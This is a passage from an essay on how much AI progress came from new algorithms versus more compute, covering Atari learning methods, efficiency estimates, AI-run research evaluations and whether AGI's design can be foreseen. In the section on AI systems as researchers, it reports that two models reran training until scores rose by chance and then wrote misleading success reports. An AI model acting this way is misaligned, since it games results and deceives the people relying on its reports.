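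Liang and colleagues trained Blob-PROST 24 times on each game. Its median trial beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games, and its best trial did so in 32. DQN reached 75% of a human's score in 29 games, while Blob-PROST's median trial did so in 20. Liang and colleagues judged their program competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

The comparison is rough because of how DeepMind had tested DQN. Liang and colleagues made three main criticisms:

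- DeepMind reported only one training run per game, so nobody could tell how much of a score was luck.
- It measured performance at intervals during training and reported the best version of the network, which can hide a later collapse. Some of Liang's own runs improved steadily for a long time, then suddenly got much worse and never recovered.
- It gave the program information about each game, namely which joystick actions had distinct effects and when the player lost a life.

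Liang and colleagues also noted that DeepMind had compared DQN with linear programs that had much less training. For comparison, they used the same restricted set of actions as DeepMind, but they did not give their program information about lost lives.

Without a graphics card, Blob-PROST was much faster than DQN. On a 3.2 GHz desktop processor, it made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, depending on the game, while DQN made about five. At those speeds, a full training run takes between a day and a half and just over eight days for Blob-PROST, and nearly four months for DQN. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, a similarly priced machine ten years older would have needed between five months and more than two years to train Blob-PROST. The method would have made learning Atari games practical several years earlier than DQN did, but is unlikely to have done so in the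 early 1990s.

Liang and colleagues designed their features by studying a network that already played well. Their result shows which of DQN's assumptions mattered, but not that anyone would have thought of them without DQN. On the other hand, the Arcade Learning Environment was new when DQN appeared, so researchers had spent little time on linear features for it. Blob-PROST suggests that some of DQN's lead in 2013 came from weak competing methods. Blobs suit the flat colours of old video games and would be much less useful in photographs.

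### Learning from each step only once

Experience replay contributed most to DQN's scores, and it also accounts for most of the program's memory and much of its arithmetic. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) removed it in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*. Their program, like TD-Gammon, learns from each step as it happens and then discards that step. The results below come from their 2026 revision of the method.

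They first confirmed the problem by cutting DQN's memory to a single step. Even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each of 58 Atari games, the typical result was close to random play. Larger memories generally helped, but learning became reliable only with a very large one.

Their recipe, Stream-X, adds five ingredients to an ordinary method such as Q-learning:

1. **Eligibility traces** spread each correction over earlier estimates, like the sum in Tesauro's rule for TD-Gammon, without storing the steps themselves. At every step, the program multiplies each weight's old trace by 0.79 and adds the rate at which the current estimate changes with that weight. A step's contribution falls to about a tenth after ten steps.
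2. **Normalised signals** put all games on a similar scale. The program subtracts a running average from each input and divides by its typical variation. It also divides each reward by the typical variation of recent rewards.
3. **Layer normalisation** does something similar inside the network. Before each squashing function or its equivalent, it shifts and scales the sums in a layer so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, sums of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.
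4. **Sparse initialisation** sets about 95% of the weights to zero at the start. Each early update then disturbs fewer of the network's other estimates. All the weights can still change during training.
5. **Bounded updates** limit how far one surprising step can move a weight.

For the last ingredient, the program multiplies the temporal-difference error by the trace to get a proposed change u for each weight. It then computes:

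v = the larger of β · (previous v) and |u|

change in weight = α · u / (v + ε)

Here α is the step size, β is 0.99995 and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose u is usually about 1, so v is about 1 and the weight moves by about α. If u jumps to 10, v immediately becomes 10, and the weight still moves by only α. v then shrinks slowly, halving in about 14,000 steps, so ordinary updates stay small for a while. With RMSProp, a common older method that divides by a running average instead, a single spike can move the weight by up to about 30 times the step size. The 2024 version of Stream-X used one shared limit for the whole network, which made updates smaller as networks grew.

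Some of these ingredients are old. Eligibility traces and Q-learning date from the 1980s, and B. P. Welford published the formula for keeping a running average and variance in 1962. Layer normalisation dates from 2016. Methods from 2012 and 2014 already used a decaying maximum to control step sizes, but applied it differently. The rule for spreading the zero weights over the layers is from 2024. None of the newer parts needs much computation.

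Elsayed and colleagues chose the settings for Stream-Q, their version of Q-learning, on a simplified set of games and then used the same settings for all 58 Atari games. They report that Stream-X often matched methods with replay. One comparison used a scale on which 0 is random play and 1 is the best result any tested method reached on a game. The median over the 58 games was 0.975 for a version of Stream-X based on Sarsa, 0.662 for DQN with a memory of a million steps, and 0.148 for plain Q-learning without replay. The scale slightly favors Stream-X because Stream-X often set the top score, and the comparison leaves out the many improved versions of DQN.

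Removing one ingredient at a time had different effects in different games. In Frostbite, removing any one of layer normalisation, normalised inputs, scaled rewards or traces lowered scores severely. In Enduro, only removing the bounded updates made much difference. The tests therefore do not identify a single missing idea that would have made streaming work in the 1990s, and another combination might work as well.

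Stream-Q also needs much less arithmetic than DQN. Its layer sizes imply about 3.2 million multiply-adds per forward pass, and it makes one update on one step at a time:

3.2 million × 2 × 3 × 50 million steps ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

That is less than half of what the 2013 version of DQN used for each game and about a twenty-third of what the 2015 version used. If prices fall tenfold every five years, a 23-fold saving equals almost seven years of hardware progress.

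Elsayed and colleagues also ran Stream-Q on a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer, with a 240 MHz processor and 512 kilobytes of memory. The program learned a simple version of Pong from two stacked images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the same chip ran the game. Its network had 4,539 weights, and the data it kept between steps took up about 70 kilobytes. Over a run of 500,000 steps, its win rate rose from about 45% in the first 50,000 to about 97% in the last 50,000. The opponent was a fairly weak scripted player that misjudged the height of the ball.

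This network needs about 61,000 multiply-adds per forward pass, nearly the same as LeCun's zip-code network. The run took about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, roughly three times as many as the zip-code run, so LeCun's 1989 workstation could have done it in one to two weeks. If somebody had known the method, a program could have learned to play a simple video game from pixels more than 20 years before DQN.

Finding the recipe took far more computation than using it. Elsayed and colleagues ran Stream-Q 30 times on each of the 58 games. By the same count, these final tests took about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than three times as much as training AlexNet, not counting the method's development or any tests of competing methods. Researchers in 1990 could have used smaller games, but they could not have checked so thoroughly whether an ingredient helped in general.

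Later work suggests that an even older idea can help. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, decide how far an update should move the estimate, then calculate the step size that achieves this. For instance, to close a tenth of the gap between an estimate of 5 and a target of 7, the program uses a step size that moves the estimate to about 5.2. A rule published in 1967 for simple linear filters works in the same way. Their programs, which also use eligibility traces and a scaling method from 2012, often did as well as methods with replay.

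Streaming has had less success with difficult robot tasks. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested it on simulated robots, using the update rules from the 2024 version. They began with networks already trained in batches, because learning to walk or handle objects from scratch by streaming was inefficient. A four-legged robot then adapted well to changes such as a broken leg, but robots that handled objects recovered less and tended to get worse over time. The results on Atari games therefore don't show that replay and large batches were never necessary.

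### Evolution on many processors

The experiments described so far apply new ideas to problems that older machines might have handled. In 2017, two groups did the opposite and ran learning methods from the 1970s on modern hardware. Both methods copy evolution by making random changes to a network's weights and favouring the changes that score well. Neither uses backpropagation or a value function.

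Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, revived evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The program makes many slightly altered copies of a network, lets each play a game, and moves the weights towards the changes that earned high scores:

new weights = old weights + α · (1 / nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

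Here n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the random changes, εᵢ is the random change in copy i before scaling by σ, and Fᵢ is that copy's score. Suppose there is one weight, σ is 0.1, and the program tests two copies, one with the weight raised by 0.1 and one with it lowered by 0.1. If the first scores 12 and the second 8, the sum is 12 − 8 = 4, and dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives 20. Because the result is positive, the program raises the weight. With millions of weights, a single score gives little information about each one, so the method needs a great many games.

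Those games can run at the same time, which suits large computers. Every processor has the random numbers the others are using, so the processors only need to exchange scores. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on each of 51 Atari games using 720 processor cores for about an hour. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than A3C, a 2016 method from DeepMind that trained for a day. The method needed three to ten times as much game experience to match A3C, but about a third of the arithmetic for the same amount of play.

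Evolution strategies, an old method, did not work reliably on video games without a newer technique. In some games, networks with randomly altered weights always chose the same action whatever was on the screen, so no copy did better than the rest and there was nothing to learn from. Salimans and colleagues solved this with virtual batch normalisation, a 2016 technique that rescales signals inside the network and makes the network more sensitive to small differences between images. Without it, a researcher with a supercomputer in the 1990s might have tried evolution strategies on video games and given up.

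*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Uber, used an even simpler method, a genetic algorithm of the kind John Holland popularised in the 1970s. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random networks, plays a game with each, and keeps the best few. To make the next generation, it repeatedly copies one of these at random and adds a little noise to the copy's weights. It also carries over the best network unchanged.

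Researchers used a simple genetic algorithm to train a network with more than four million weights on each of 13 Atari games. Many in the field had assumed that such an algorithm would fail with so many weights. Training took about four hours per game on one desktop computer with 4 GPUs and 48 processor cores, compared with 7 to 10 days for DQN. The genetic algorithm beat DQN on six of the 13 games, and on seven after running six times longer.

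Such and colleagues see this as another case of an old algorithm working well once it has enough computing power. That is good evidence for the hardware view, but several details weaken it. The genetic algorithm had a billion frames of experience and DQN only 200 million. The researchers chose some of the games because evolution strategies had done well on them, although they also included others on which that method had done badly. In Skiing and Venture, the best network in the first generation was already better than a fully trained DQN. That network had random weights, so its success reflects DQN's weakness on those games more than the strength of evolution.

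The genetic algorithm also used less arithmetic than DQN, since it never makes a backward pass. A network of this design with four million weights needs about 16 million multiply-adds per decision. If it makes one decision every four frames, as DQN does, a billion frames take about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The table compares estimates for one game on a workstation from about 2002 that performs 10⁹ FLOP per second.

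| Method | FLOP per game | Time on the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Stream-Q | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ | 11 days |
| DQN (2013) | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 27 days |
| Genetic algorithm | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 3 months |
| DQN (2015) | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 8 to 9 months |

The genetic algorithm would have suited the supercomputers of the 1990s better than the other methods because the members of its population can play separately, while DQN and Stream-Q have to make their updates one after another. In 1997, ASCI Red could have finished training on one game in about nine hours at 17% of its peak speed. The network, at about 16 megabytes, would have fitted in the memory of a single node. A 1970s learning method and a convolutional network could therefore have learned some Atari games from pixels 16 years before DQN. But the network's layout and image processing came from DQN, and Such and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings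 on six games before choosing one.

### A transformer on a 1970s computer

A few hobbyists have run modern methods on actual old machines. In *ATTN/11*, a programmer known as dbrll describes a single-layer transformer written in assembly language for the PDP-11, a minicomputer first sold in 1970. The transformer learns to reverse a list of digits. According to BestHub's *Training a Transformer on a 1970s PDP‑11 Takes Only 5.5 Minutes*, it has 1,216 weights and reaches 100% accuracy.

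The training run took 350 steps on a real PDP-11/34A with 32 kilobytes of memory, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. The programmer, dbrll, replaced ordinary decimal arithmetic with whole numbers and looked up exponentials and logarithms in tables. The Adam optimizer would have taken too much memory because it stores two extra numbers for every weight, so dbrll set a separate step size for each layer by hand. In an earlier project, dbrll used backpropagation to teach a network a simple logical function on an IBM 1130, a computer from 1965.

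These projects show that researchers could have tested backpropagation, and even a tiny transformer, decades before anyone did, but not that the results would have convinced anybody. An ordinary program can reverse a list of digits instantly, and a researcher in 1975 could not have inferred from this task that the same design, made millions of times larger, could write essays. The programmer also developed the network in modern software before translating it for the PDP-11.

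A commenter on Hacker News, apparently dbrll, drew a stronger conclusion, that the hardware "was never the bottleneck, the ideas were". The commenter added that a Cray T3E supercomputer from the mid-1990s could have handled the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Whether this is right depends on whether "handled" means training the model or running it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, typically a short word or part of a longer one, so one pass through ten billion tokens would take 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. ASCI Red would have needed 80 days at its Linpack speed, or about 11 months at 17% of its peak. Someone would also have had to collect the text. Running the trained model takes far less computation. A workstation of the early 1990s with half a gigabyte of memory could have produced one token every 25 seconds.

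## How much of measured progress comes from algorithms and how much from compute

Stream-Q learned Atari games with about 1/23 of the arithmetic that the 2015 DQN used. If the two programs had played equally well, 23 would be Stream-Q's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for the same performance. This measure lets us compare the contributions of ideas and hardware in the same units.

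Suppose an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach 80% accuracy and a new one needs 100. The new method's gain is 10. If the same two methods need 100,000 and 2,000 units to reach 90% accuracy, the gain at that accuracy is 50. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs only C / f(C) units to match what the old one achieves with C. In the example, f(1,000) = 10 and f(100,000) = 50. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with compute, as here, and scale-invariant if it saves the same factor at every scale.

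Gains from compute and better methods multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. If compute grows 100-fold and better methods make it ten times as effective, the result is the same as using 1,000 times the compute with the old methods. Better methods supplied one of these three factors of ten, so their share on a log scale is a third.

### From AlexNet to language models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained image-recognition networks from different years until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it used half as much arithmetic per pass through the training images and needed 22 times fewer passes. Efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper.

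A 44-fold saving in compute equals about eight years of hardware progress at Schmidhuber's rate. In 2002, a machine that cost as much as Krizhevsky's would have taken about 18 months to train AlexNet, but only about 12 days to reach the same accuracy with the methods of 2019. Researchers in 2002 would still have lacked the training photographs, and they would have had trouble finding some of the methods because those came from automated design searches.

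The 44-fold figure depends on training details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if Krizhevsky had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the step size shrank during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that better methods and more compute were together equivalent to a 7.5-million-fold increase in compute for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. Since actual compute grew 300,000-fold, methods contributed a factor of about 25, or a fifth of the growth on a log scale. But this estimate counts only compute savings on things AI could already do, and they thought new abilities were probably a larger part of progress.

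Anson Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated from data on hundreds of models that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling in efficiency about every eight months. Compute grew by a factor of roughly ten million, so methods supplied nearly two fifths of the combined gain on a log scale.

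This estimate came from historical data rather than controlled experiments. Developers with better methods also tended to use more compute, so the effects of methods and compute are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

### Undoing the improvements one at a time

To find the source of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. These parts included the function each unit applies to its sum, the way the network records word order, and the optimiser, which sets the size of each weight's steps. Most changes accounted for less than a factor of two, and the choice of step-size schedule made almost no difference.

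They also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can connect any token directly with the earlier ones. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap.

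Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested. These were factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their weights for each token), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor was about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from scale, since the 7.9-fold gain applies only to very small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and measured how much compute each design needed to reach a given loss. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. To reach a loss of 5.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, or about 1 in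 80, it needed 29 times as much.

The results follow a simple formula:

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Tenfold more compute removes about 19% of a transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. An LSTM needs about 24 times more compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times more, so the gap between them widens as compute grows.

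A transformer with several parts reverted to their 2017 versions had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. Most of the change in scaling therefore came from the switch to transformers rather than from later refinements.

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger network and more text. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the network about 29 times larger but uses only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, about tenfold each. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. Once models are large, following the old rule becomes less efficient as compute increases.

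The table gives the estimated gains at a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between network and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total, and the gap might come from better data, many small improvements or errors in either estimate.

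### A long extrapolation

Nobody trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP to check these figures. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 depends on the curves continuing unchanged up to about 65,000 times that compute. With the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. In both cases the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain.

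The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little similar work on LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The figure for the new division of compute was calculated as if developers had followed the two published rules, but it is unclear whether many did.

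In the measured range, a transformer trained with only about 10¹⁵ FLOP already matches an LSTM trained with eight times as much. A workstation from about 2002, at 10⁹ FLOP per second, could have trained that transformer in 12 days and the matching LSTM in three months. An ordinary laboratory could therefore have observed the advantage some 15 years before anyone published the transformer. This looks like an idea lag, but both models would have given the right word a probability of about 1 in 200, and it is hard to imagine that anyone would have concluded from such results that they were the future of AI.

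### Where the line between ideas and hardware blurs

In these experiments, replacing the LSTM with a transformer gave a gain of a factor of 7.9 on a small compute budget. Giving the transformer about 27 times more compute raised the factor to 29. That increase required no new idea, but more compute would not have produced it without the transformer, so any division of credit between algorithms and compute depends on the accounting method.

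The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on which method is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with steadily more compute and never changes the method. The method's gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that growing compute budgets, rather than steady invention, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

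How much researchers gain from better algorithms also depends on how much compute they have. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from 2012 to 2023 may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years. One commenter in the debate about Yudkowsky and Hanson thought modern papers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than modern chips. For language models, the papers would have helped least on small machines, though a 20-fold gain still equals over six years of hardware progress at Schmidhuber's rate. AlexNet differs because Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold saving at AlexNet's own modest scale.

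### Estimates for recent models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on this scale is about one point. They assumed that a model's ability depends on its training compute F and on the quality b of its methods and data:

ability = k · ln F + b

To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Llama, Meta's open models, because each family used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so tenfold more compute adds about 0.39 points. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.30 points a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.30/0.168), or about six.

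The abilities of the best models rose by a total of 0.55 points a year, so methods and data accounted for a little over half of the rise. This share is very uncertain. Data from one Llama family imply that the compute needed falls fourfold each year, while data from another imply twentyfold, and the full range of estimates is from 1 (no saving) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that k is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test whether gains depend on compute.

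On this estimate, a developer that kept its training compute constant would still gain about 0.3 points a year from better methods and data. That seems to conflict with Gundlach's finding that most of the gains depend on growing compute.

A large developer can keep its training compute steady and still get the full benefit of each new method, because it already works at a scale where scale-dependent methods work well. A small laboratory with the same papers would gain much less.

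The two studies also cover different kinds of progress. Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and stopped at 2023. They left out later training stages and reasoning models, while the test scores that Ho and colleagues used reflect both. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes figures OpenAI published in November 2026, which show that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predicted text about equally well despite being nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. However, OpenAI tested the models on little text, and models split text into tokens differently, which can distort the comparison. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3.

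### How laboratories probably measure progress

Separating algorithmic progress from growth in compute matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without more hardware. Such forecasts often depend on a ratio r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, an r estimated from those gains will be too high for a period when compute stays fixed.

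Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with their previous one, not with an LSTM. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the new methods at the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

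In this example, about three quarters of the gain on a log scale remains after the correction, because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Gundlach's comparison covers more than a decade of growth. Comparing each model with the last one also avoids counting the move from LSTMs to transformers again every time budgets grow. But Davidson is guessing how the companies calculate their figures, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check.

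His correction also takes the new methods as given. With fixed compute, researchers might not find them as quickly.

### The compute behind new ideas

Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. For each innovation, he totaled the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it. Nine needed almost none, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and didn't require a full training run. Among the others, experimental compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.3-fold annual improvement in computing per dollar. Researchers were therefore spending more on experiments as well as benefiting from cheaper chips.

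The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, 85 times as much as training AlexNet. At 17% of their peak speeds, ASCI Red would have needed five years to run them, and Roadrunner could have finished them in two days in 2008, nine years before the paper. But hardly anyone could use hardware that fast for language research.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

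This may underestimate how much compute it takes to develop ideas. The papers report the experiments their authors chose to publish, not all the failed attempts that came first. They also leave out earlier research an innovation built on and many of the later tests at larger scale. But researchers with little compute would have been more careful with it, so some of the larger experiments may have been unnecessary.

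### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do some of this research, so compute can produce ideas more directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. They gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research and up to 40 hours on one H100. The model decided what to try, and a separate coding agent carried it out. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

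Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about nine hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 20. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the successful ones combined known methods. The human experts did not invent anything either, and 72% of their submissions also combined known methods. The test may therefore leave little room for invention, and it mainly shows that models have become very efficient at searching among existing ideas.

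The 40-hour limit also excludes the compute a model uses to think. In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 do more thinking while it waited for results. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement, and total costs rose by 53%. Part of what looks like better judgement may therefore come from extra thinking compute that the limit doesn't count.

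*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human method that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's method did not help.

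Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, then wrote misleading reports of their success. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but did not match its results. So far the test covers only one human invention, which may have been unusually hard to find.

Other evaluations point to similar weaknesses in choosing what to pursue:

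- A Princeton-led team gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers, as described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents suggested some directions that impressed the original authors, but dropped them after tests on poor data. The authors rejected both of the resulting papers.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the work that human researchers went on to publish. The agents were better at finding the general directions than the specific approaches people chose. This measures agreement with other researchers, who may themselves have missed good ideas.

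Models can speed up research without inventing much, because a lot of the work is engineering. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, later estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

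New methods still need testing at full scale. In an Anthropic experiment reported in The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after a week, on a scale where 1 means the stronger model reaches its full ability. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. All of this work used small models. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that it sold to customers, it produced no significant improvement.

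## The argument that the architecture of future general systems cannot be foreseen

A method can work well on small models and do nothing for a large one. The reverse also happens, and a method that looks poor on small machines may win on large ones. This makes it hard to say today what architecture a future general AI system will have. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The designs that won between 2012 and 2017 had been in print for years or decades, among many rivals that never succeeded.
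2. Tests on the computers of the time could not show which design would win.
3. Researchers today are in the same position with regard to AGI.
4. So nobody can foresee the design of the first AGI.

Gwern comes closest to making this argument in print. He argues that researchers had the ideas but not the means to "sort rubbish from revolution". One of his examples is the residual connection, which AlphaGo Zero used. He says someone introduced it in the 1980s, to no effect, and others reinvented it in 2015. But Gwern does not take the third step. After AlexNet, he gradually came to think that further changes to deep learning had a real chance of leading to human-level AI.

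In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) of Google DeepMind applies the second step to the present, asking how anyone can reliably compare methods at a size where only one training run is feasible.

### Not yet invented, or not yet recognised

The future design could be unforeseeable because nobody has invented it yet, or because somebody has published it but nobody can tell that it is the right one.

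In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, says he believes that nobody has yet invented the architecture of AGI. He expects that large language models will never become AGI and that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" has yet to be discovered. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The plan for this algorithm has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet the algorithm enabled humans to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes argues that a simulation based on a correct and complete theory of the cortex could do everything the cortex does, but neuroscientists have dozens of theories and the simulations based on them are toys.

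Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered, because good ideas can stay hidden for a long time. His examples include wheels on suitcases and causal inference (working out from data what causes what), which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. He expects language models to help find the new algorithm only as much as a search engine or a software library might. They may help more, since Claude Opus 5.5 already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test.

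If hardware was the main cause of past delays, the design of AGI is more likely to have been published already. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation were available from the late 1980s but had to wait for bigger machines and datasets. If the main cause was a lack of ideas, it is more likely that nobody has thought of the design yet, just as nobody had thought of the variational autoencoder in 1990.

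Byrnes's view fits an idea lag. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, so thousands of laboratories would already have the compute and lack only the method. Anyone could run such a design at full size, so it would be easy to recognise once somebody published a working version. A complete design can stay unrecognised for decades only if a convincing test costs more than its supporters can afford.

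AlexNet was a mix of the two cases. Nearly all of its parts had been published by 2005, but nobody had combined them in a network that large, so someone who had read all the literature would have known the parts but not the design.

### Two methods whose curves cross

Small tests can mislead even if nobody makes a mistake. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power of the compute used to train it. Some of their trends held over more than seven factors of ten. Suppose two methods follow laws of this kind, with compute C measured in units of one small experiment:

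error of method A = 40% × C^(−0.10)

error of method B = 80% × C^(−0.15)

In the small experiment, B makes twice as many errors as A, but ten times more compute removes about 29% of B's errors, compared with about 21% of A's.

| Compute | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 28% |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 1 billion | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 trillion | 2.5% | 1.3% |

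The curves cross where C^(0.15 − 0.10) = 80/40, which gives C = 2²⁰, or about a million. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years and budgets stay the same, B needs 30 years to catch up. Until then, A will do better in any comparison at the largest affordable size. But at the bottom of the table, B could match A's error with a hundredth of the compute.

Somebody who measures the slope can see B's advantage much earlier. Experiments at 1, 10 and 100 units give errors of 40%, 32% and 25% for A and 80%, 57% and 40% for B. Extending both curves gives only a rough prediction of where they cross, because the crossing point depends on a small difference between two exponents. If B's true exponent were 0.17, the curves would cross at about 20,000 units, after 21 years. If it were 0.13, they would cross at about 10 billion units, after 50 years.

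Exponents can be measured more precisely than that. Gundlach and colleagues, whose transformers pulled further ahead of LSTMs as compute grew, estimated the LSTM's exponent to within 0.001. With that margin of error on B's exponent, the crossing would lie between 0.8 and 1.4 million units. The margin holds only if the curve keeps the same shape outside the measured range.

### Curves from real networks

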